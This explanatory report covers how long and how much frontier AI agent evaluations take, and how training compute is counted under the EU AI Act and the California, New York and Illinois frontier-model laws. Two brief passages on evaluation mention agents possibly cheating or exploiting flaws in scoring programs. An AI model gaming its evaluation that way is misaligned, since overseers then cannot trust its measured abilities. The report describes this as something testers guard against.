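Suppose testers give an agent 200 tasks, with five attempts at each and three hours per attempt. That makes 1,000 attempts and 3,000 hours of agent work.

| Environments running at once | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 days | 3.4 years |
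| 100 | 30 hours | 12.5 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 30 hours |

Any environments beyond 1,000 sit idle. The ten rounds have to run one after another because testers revise their method after seeing each round's results. They may discover that a tool was broken, that the agent ran out of tokens or that the instructions were confusing. The 30 hours exclude the time testers spend reading results and deciding what to change.

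Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that parallel agents in an AI safety research project worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, one round of the example costs $67,500 and ten rounds cost $675,000. If testers use only 20 tasks while revising in the first nine rounds and run all 200 in the last, the total falls to about $128,000, but the ten rounds still take 30 hours.

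### What more chips cannot shorten

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the organization's standard evaluation procedure. Testers first set up access to the model and choose a scaffold using a small development set. They then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring program.

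Amdahl's law applies here too. If the runs take one day out of 14, infinitely fast chips would shorten the evaluation by only 7%.

The choice of software can also change the result, which is one reason testers need several rounds. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a different system, o3's estimated result on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Much of this variation is noise, but o3's drop in average score was statistically significant.

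The programs an agent runs can be slow no matter what hardware the model uses. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes on standard hardware. An agent that tries 100 ideas one after another would now wait about three hours for results, compared with 75 hours at the original speed. Websites cause similar delays when they load slowly or limit how often a visitor may request a page.

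In 2026, METR had six models work on this contest, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run for the agent and its experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speedup. Running all six models once could cost up to $60,000 in total, much more than most short-answer tests.

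Human baselines, the times that people need for the same tasks, are expensive as well. The original measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used over 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. Those hours would cost about $380,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. A hundred people could share the work, but an eight-hour task would still take one of them a full working day. Testers can reuse the times for every later model, so they should collect them well before a release.

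### How tests lengthen as models improve

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. For each model, researchers fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a human expert. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
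| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, which explains that it is so wide because testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. In January 2026, METR had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Within weeks, a progress report by METR (2026) described the new collection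 as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than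 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR. If they work four times as fast, testers can expect roughly these running times with unlimited chips:

| Time a person needs | One attempt | Ten rounds | Ten rounds, with a day of analysis after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
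| 12 hours | 3 hours | 30 hours | 11 days |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 42 hours | 17 days | 27 days |
| 334 hours (two working months) | 84 hours | 35 days | 45 days |

Analysis takes up nearly all the time in an evaluation of short tasks. With month-long tasks, the attempts take longer than the analysis, and more chips can't shorten the attempts.

If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimates it has since 2023, it would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month in about mid-2027. If it doubled every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, it would reach a working month in about January 2027. The fourfold speed may be too low. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude did what would normally be two or three days of work in about two hours, and at that pace a month-long task would take less than a day.

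### Many attempts or one long one

Testers with a fixed budget can buy many short attempts or a few long ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.5, the chance that at least one of six attempts succeeds is 98%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts help less. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was therefore about 50%, but even many attempts would have solved only about two thirds of the tasks.

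This also affects how many attempts are worth running. Suppose GPT-5 solves the mixed third of the tasks half the time. With 200 tasks split this way, running five attempts per task instead of one lowers the standard error of its average score only from 3.5 to 3.0 percentage points. Running one attempt on each of 1,000 different tasks would lower it to 1.6, but would require writing 800 more tasks.

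Giving a model many attempts at a task and counting it as solved if any of them succeeds overstates the model's ability when a real user couldn't tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker can check whether hacking code works, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure of that danger. Someone who asks for a research report usually can't check it as easily, so the average attempt is a better measure. Picking the best result also favors lucky attempts. In the speedrun test, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

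Short attempts can also understate ability, because some problems only appear after an agent has fixed earlier ones. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, these new problems only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. Sixteen separate one-hour attempts can't replace 16 hours of such work. Similarly, METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could split them up.

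In a single long attempt, the agent may fail because it makes a bad choice early on or runs out of tokens, and one failure is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. A long attempt also gives the agent more time to find a flaw in the scoring program, which would make it look better than it is. The most important long tasks are therefore worth several full-length attempts run in parallel, even if that leaves money for fewer tasks.

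Agents can also work in parallel and share what they learn, as they did in Anthropic's $18,000 project. They recovered 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which would have taken a single agent 33 days. A test that forbids such cooperation could miss much of what a well-funded user can do, although Anthropic's result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

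### Testing within 30 days

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the US government early access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) places them before public release. Mondaq's legal summary, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), places them before release to "other trusted partners", which would leave extra time if the public gets the model later. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports, so outsiders can't tell how officials divide up the time.

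Thirty days are enough for METR's usual procedure, and if it takes two weeks, testers would have just enough time to repeat it after the developer changes the model. The ten rounds of three-hour attempts would also fit, leaving about 19 days if each round needs a day of analysis. With month-long tasks, the same plan would take 27 days, and a broken tool or a late start would push it past the deadline. METR's 11-week study at Anthropic would have fit within the earlier draft's 90 days but not within 30.

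Before the new model arrives, testers can write tasks, time people on them and try out the scaffold on older models, which leaves the 30 days for testing the new one. If they need more than 30 days, the developer has to let them start on an unfinished version, and they then have to check whether the results still hold for the final one.

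## Counting a run's compute for a legal threshold

The EU and three American states attach duties to AI models whose training takes more than a set number of operations. Including its RL stage, the example run takes 1.28×10^25 operations, slightly above the EU's threshold for the most capable models and far below the American ones. Because the run is so close to the EU threshold, whether it exceeds it can depend on which operations count and how the developer measures them.

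### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | Threshold, in operations | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | August 2025 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | August 2025 | All of the above, plus notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
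| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | Transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, safety framework for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration for large developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027 | Similar to California, plus yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |

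The AI Act sets only the higher of the two EU thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Exceptions include a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier draft proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that its smallest example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

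The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider, the company or other body that puts it on the EU market, then has the additional duties in the table, even if the model is open source. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

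The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power, from 2 August, to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A reform package called the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's other deadlines, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to The National Law Review. The industry group CCIA had complained that the proposed package left an "outdated compute threshold" in place (Euronews, 2025). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

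The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer is covered as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute. It must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

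New York uses the same wording to define a frontier model in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). This text replaced the original RAISE Act, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay a share of oversight costs. The law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

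Illinois followed on 6 July, when its governor signed the first state law to require independent audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The law also sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start only in January 2028. A developer that first qualifies as large later gets 90 days before its audits begin, according to Wilson Sonsini.

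California and New York define what to count but give no method for counting it and no margin of error. A developer in either state therefore has to make choices that the Commission has largely made for providers in the EU.

### Why a limit on speed is different

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data center with a fast internal network and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

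A limit on total operations applies to a model, whereas a limit on speed applies to a machine, whatever it is used for. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has only a tenth of the speed set in the order, but at 40% utilisation it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. A cluster at the speed limit could complete the same run in 29 days at that utilisation, or it could be used only to answer users' queries. A developer could also stay under the speed limit by dividing a run among several sites, which would leave the total number of operations unchanged or increase it.

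Speed is much easier for an outside inspector to check than total operations. The inspector can estimate speed from the number and type of chips in a building, but needs the developer's records to work out how many operations were used to train a particular model. A speed limit still has to specify a numerical precision. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, about 51,000 chips would reach 10^20 operations per second.

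### What counts in the EU

For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the training compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model has crossed the higher threshold of 10^25, it counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other later training | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |
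| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or starts from | Training a parent model from which the new one learns by distillation |
| | Training separate models that score or guide the new one |
| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |
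| | Recomputing intermediate values to save memory |

Discarded data can add a lot to the compute count. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Suppose a developer uses the example model to generate 10 trillion tokens of private training text and keeps 1 trillion. Generating the text takes 2×10^24 operations, more than three times the 6×10^23 needed to train the model on the tokens kept.

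The guidelines don't mention RL rollouts, but rollouts are also private text that a model generates to improve. They should therefore count, including the ones the developer throws away. It is less clear whether to count the compute for running a model that grades the rollouts. The exclusion covers training that model, but running it during RL arguably contributes to the new model's capabilities.

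The count also doesn't restart when a developer updates a model. The Commission treats everything the same provider does after the start of the main pretraining run, including work after release, as part of one model's life. A model that takes 9.5×10^24 operations to pretrain could therefore cross the threshold a year later through additional RL. If a developer merges the parameters of two models, as Reflection did at the end of its RL work on Beam, the training of both counts. Any training they share, such as a pretraining run, should presumably count only once.

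### The two estimation methods

Providers can choose any method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. They must write down their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission describes two common methods.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the run uses several types of chip, the provider uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type. The method therefore works for a run spread over several sites, provided someone collects the figures from all of them.

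In the architecture-based method, the provider multiplies the number of forward and backward passes by the operations in each. For a large dense language model, this comes to about 6 operations per parameter per token, the rule used for the example run. A token counts every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

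The example run gives the same result either way:

- **Hardware:** 10,000 chips × 3.03 million seconds × 989×10^12 × 0.4 = 1.2×10^25.
- **Architecture:** 6 × 100 billion parameters × 20 trillion tokens = 1.2×10^25.

This agreement does not confirm the estimate independently, because the 35 days came from the same formula. Real runs have a similar problem. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from tokens per second and the operations each token needs, so a hardware-based estimate that uses their figure repeats the architecture-based estimate. An independent check would need readings from the chips' own counters, corrected for recomputation.

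In one of the Commission's examples, the assumed utilisation determines whether an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips passes the threshold for a general-purpose model. Assuming 50% utilisation gives 1.08×10^23 operations, just over the threshold. The more usual assumption of 40% would give 0.86×10^23, just under it.

The Commission offers the short formula only for dense models and defines the parameter count as the total. Applying it unchanged to a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would put the model's training compute well over the EU threshold, although counting only the active parameters puts it well under.

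According to a footnote, the formula can ignore attention when a dense model has more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 8,000 tokens, that threshold is only about 700 parameters, which practically every model exceeds. The comparison probably should have used the model's width, which determines how much compute attention adds. For the example run, attention could add up to 15% to pretraining and bring the total to about 1.46×10^25.

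### The example run

| Part of the run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2×10^25 |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens in RL | 0.02×10^25 |
| Training on those tokens | 0.06×10^25 |
| Total | 1.28×10^25 |

If this estimate is off by up to 30% in either direction, the true figure lies between 0.9×10^25 and 1.66×10^25. The lower end is below the EU threshold, but the developer must still notify the Commission, because the duty depends on the estimate. A provider that estimates 8×10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, has also exceeded it if the true figure is 30% higher, at 1.04×10^25. Providers whose estimates are below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring their compute during training and afterwards.

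The run would need almost eight times as much compute to reach the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. No plausible error would bring it close, so it falls outside all three.

### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. Large runs take a lot of planning, so the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before pretraining starts. The example run would cross the threshold on about the 29th of its 35 days. Its developer would know this from the plan before training began, so a notice sent only after the crossing would be at least two weeks late.

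The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, here 1.3×10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it. The provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced despite its compute, using actual or forecast test results, for example. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safety measures don't justify an exemption because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

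When many organisations train a model together, as in the runs over the internet, the provider is usually whoever coordinates the group. The coordinator would have to add up everyone's compute, although participants may know only their own share.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission considers a company that modifies another company's released model to be the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, that is about 4.3×10^24 operations. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3×10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

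At 40% utilisation and October's rent, 4.3×10^24 operations of ordinary training would take 3.0 million H100-hours and cost about $8 million. Reaching the same count through RL would take more than five times the RL in the example run and cost about $22 million if generation ran at 5% of peak. Two companies could therefore spend the same amount modifying the same model and have different legal duties.

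In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects the one-third rule to exempt most modifications. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that come with that classification.

California and New York have no such fraction. Their laws apply to a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that adds a little training to someone else's model therefore seems to be outside the definition, though the wording is open to some dispute because the model's count includes the original run. Companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are clearly outside the New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance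 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set modifiers a fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A fixed limit is easier to apply because a modifier needs to know only its own compute. But training on the same amount of text takes more operations on a larger model, so a fixed limit is stricter for modifiers of large models. The Commission chose a fraction to avoid this difference in treatment.

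### How the hardware can distort the count

The next table shows what happens to the example run's total of 1.28×10^25 if a developer makes one mistake and gets everything else right.

| Mistake | Resulting total | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chips' peak speed for pretraining | 3.1×10^25 | Tokens processed per second, or in total |
| Multiplying utilisation at 16 bits by the 8-bit peak | 2.5×10^25 | Precision of each type of multiplication, and the peak used to calculate utilisation |
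| Counting a recomputed forward pass in pretraining | 1.7×10^25 | Training settings that show which layers the chips recomputed |
| Counting lost time as training, with 77% of time productive | 1.6×10^25 | Logs of saved states and restarts |
| Applying 40% utilisation to RL generation | 1.4×10^25 | Number of tokens generated, and number used for training |
| Counting a multiply-add as one operation | 0.64×10^25 | The formula behind the estimate |

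Most of these mistakes make the count too high because they treat time on a chip as useful arithmetic. Only the last one would bring the example run below the EU threshold. Leaving out discarded rollouts or private synthetic data would also make a count too low. Unlike the mistakes in the table, this would be hard to notice from the hardware records.

Assuming 40% utilisation for the RL stage overstates its compute by a factor of about 2.7. Its 1.54 million chip-hours would count as 2.2×10^24 operations instead of 0.8×10^24. In the example, pretraining is so much larger that the total rises by only 11%, well within the permitted 30%.

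It matters much more for a model like Beam, which used more chip-hours for RL than for pretraining. Its RL run took up to 7 million GB300-hours. At 40% utilisation, this would be 2.3×10^25 operations, far above the EU threshold. But most of those chips were generating text. If the training chips reached 40% and the generating chips about 3%, the RL run took around 5×10^24 to 6×10^24 operations. With 3.3×10^24 for pretraining, the total is about 8×10^24 to 9.5×10^24. If the training chips only matched the 21% they reached in pretraining, the total falls to about 6×10^24. These last totals are all below the threshold, but some are so close that only Reflection's token counts could show whether Beam crossed it.

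The Commission excludes recomputation, but the chips' counters include repeated operations along with new ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier, a provider relying on the counters would overstate the training compute by about 30%, which would use up the whole margin.

The guidelines have no specific rule for updates that a developer lost in a crash and then repeated. The lost updates contributed nothing to the finished model, so they should probably be left out under the general rule. A hardware-based estimate will include them unless the provider subtracts the lost time. For Beam's pretraining, multiplying all 3.2 million chip-hours by the average utilisation of 18% gives about 4.7×10^24 operations, about 40% too many. The developer could use the restart logs to identify which updates ended up in the final model.

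The Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 4 bits or 32, so a developer can't reduce the count by switching to lower precision. Precision causes errors only in hardware-based estimates, when the utilisation and peak speed refer to different precisions.

Peak speed still gives a useful upper limit on a run's compute. An H100 working at its full 16-bit speed would need 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. Anyone who used fewer H100-hours than that, and trained only at 16 bits or higher, can't have crossed the EU threshold. At 8 bits, the figure is 1.4 million hours. A cloud company or regulator that sees only the rental records could use these figures to rule out most developers, and then ask the rest for their token counts.

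### Proposals for better accounting

Erben and colleagues wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre to help the Commission apply the Act. They recommend counting by default all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in a released model, and excluding other compute only on the basis of clear criteria. The Commission's rule for the 10^25 threshold is broader and counts all compute that contributes to capabilities. In the example run, the difference is at most the 2×10^23 operations of RL generation, or less than 2% of the total. For a developer who generates large amounts of private training text, the difference could determine whether the model counts as having systemic risk.

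According to the study, any such rule will be hard to maintain. Developers now release frequent updates, which makes it difficult to tell a new model from a modified one, and most don't disclose how they divide their compute among the stages of training. The Commission avoids part of the problem by treating all of a provider's updates as one model. This simplifies the count, but the total can only go up, so a provider that keeps improving an old model may cross the threshold without ever doing a very large run.

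Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want counting rules that are hard to game but don't discourage developers from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests updates its parameters, so a rule that counts all updates would include this training and could discourage it. Exempting safety training would remove that disincentive, but developers could then try to label other training as safety work.

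Erben and colleagues suggest verifying a declared count by comparing the results of the two estimation methods, which works best if utilisation is measured independently. For finding undeclared runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Monitoring clusters would restore some advantages of the 2023 order's speed threshold, but it would still miss a run divided among many small sites.

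By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The Legislature told it to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Chip-hours are simple to use and relatively easy for outsiders to verify, but estimates of operations based on them can be several times too high. Token counts give much more accurate estimates, but usually only the developer has them.

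## Judging what a compute threshold catches and misses

A compute threshold works well if most of the models that need oversight lie above it and few others do. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. How much this weakens the case for thresholds depends on the reasons for using them.

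### Four premises and their critics

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control computing power more easily than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can find and a government can withhold, and very few companies make the best ones. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend using the count to pick out individual models. They see a threshold as a first filter that shows regulators where to look, and would leave the choice of safety measures to later tests. Four premises support this use:

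- Developers can measure training compute before they release a model.
- Large runs are costly, so a threshold spares universities and small companies.
- Few organisations have enough chips for such runs, and their data centers are easy to find.
- Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.

A developer can calculate a training run's operations from its plan, before there is a model to test. Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the total is hard to determine once a developer keeps training a finished model or builds one from many experts. The EU guidelines have since settled many of these cases. The remaining disagreements can determine whether legal duties apply to a model close to the threshold, such as Beam, but they hardly matter for distinguishing a model trained with 10^26 operations from one trained with 10^23.

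Even a run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million at October's rental prices, so either threshold exempts nearly all academic work. But if better methods keep cutting the compute needed sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take 10^25 in about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models, even as growing budgets push more models above it. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that move as models change, but a developer planning a run may then not know where the threshold will be when the run ends.

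Hooker's main objection is that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon-180B, a 2023 model that took about 3.8×10^24 operations by the 6-operations rule. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed it with about a fifth of the compute. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. A threshold can still work as a filter despite a few such reversals if the most capable models of the day are above it, but Anthropic's figures suggest that some no longer are.

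### Anthropic's disclosure

The figures come from Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of Anthropic's founders, who also worked on the 2018 study of large batches. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that some of the models took far fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

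According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish, the count includes RL and other later training. Leaving out those stages therefore doesn't explain the low figures. But Anthropic said "most" models and didn't list them. In a reply, the user Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took fewer.

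If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law because of its largest models. But the law requires incident reports only for models above the line, so an incident with a smaller model can go unreported. For example, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

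Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also said that regulators should consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of single runs.

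A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably catch many of the Claude models that the state laws miss, though some may have taken fewer operations. It would also catch many more models from other developers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 has about twice as many models above 10^25 operations as above 10^26. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would exempt some of those other models. But if methods keep improving sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

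The kind of moving threshold Hooker wants might have missed some of these models too. If it were set at a tenth of the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5×10^26 operations, it would be 5×10^25, and Claude models trained with "considerably less" than 10^26 could still fall below it.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and said that human researchers were still in control of the work.

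METR's finding concerns the change in pace and doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Training compute may have kept growing at its usual rate and contributing as much as before. A rough calculation with Ho and colleagues' formula supports METR's conclusion. Leading models used to gain about 0.55 points a year on the formula's scale, with about 0.30 of that coming from better methods. To raise the total to 1.9 times the old rate through faster compute growth alone, training compute would have had to grow about 85-fold a year instead of four- to fivefold, faster than any developer could have bought chips.

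METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic did not want to help other developers speed up. The disclosure about training compute at least points in the same direction. A regulator who watched only the size of Anthropic's runs would probably not have noticed that its rate of progress had nearly doubled.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already written in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the best score had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of that year. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, the best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models that rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The fourth showed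 no acceleration. Developers began using more RL, longer reasoning and more computing per answer within the same few months, so these trends can't show how much each contributed.

### What a count of training operations leaves out

None of the thresholds counts the computation used when people run a model. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes 2×10^14 operations. If the model instead makes 100 attempts at the question, each 100,000 tokens long, it uses 2×10^18 operations, 10,000 times as many. Eight H100s would need about 12 minutes to generate these attempts, costing about $4.50, at the rate of 13,600 tokens a second calculated earlier for contexts of 8,000 tokens. Attempts this long would run more slowly and cost more. The extra computation may produce a far better answer without changing the model's training compute.

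Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference spending could make training thresholds ineffective for governing AI. By spending more on inference, a rich user could get from a model below the threshold what everyone else gets from a model above it. His argument is weaker when developers use the extra inference during training, for example to generate rollouts or training text, because a rule can include that compute in the training total. The EU counts the compute used to generate private training text, and probably the compute used for rollouts as well.

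Answers that take a lot of computation also occupy chips, which limits how many people can get them at once. The example model would have to write 64 trillion tokens before running it had taken as many operations as training it. DeepSeek's service wrote 168 billion tokens a day in early 2025, and at that rate it would need more than a year to write that many. A regulator worried about mass use could therefore look at large serving clusters. Looking there would not help against a single attacker who needs only a few very good answers, so testers should measure what a model can do when it is given a lot of computation per answer.

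RL creates a different problem, because thresholds count it but the count barely moves. The example run's RL stage adds 7% to its training compute. If those operations had only the effect of extra pretraining, they would add about 0.01 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, which better methods add in two weeks. In practice, RL can make a much bigger difference, as a comparison that Kaplan made of OpenAI's models suggests. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

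| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These gains also include the effect of longer reasoning, so they are an upper estimate of what RL alone contributed.

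### When large runs need fewer chips

The premise that few organisations can carry out large runs still holds for the very largest. But if 10^26 operations are enough for a model near the frontier, many more organisations have enough chips to train one. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s could do that much computing in six months. That is about 0.1% of the chips in operation worldwide, measured in H100-equivalents.

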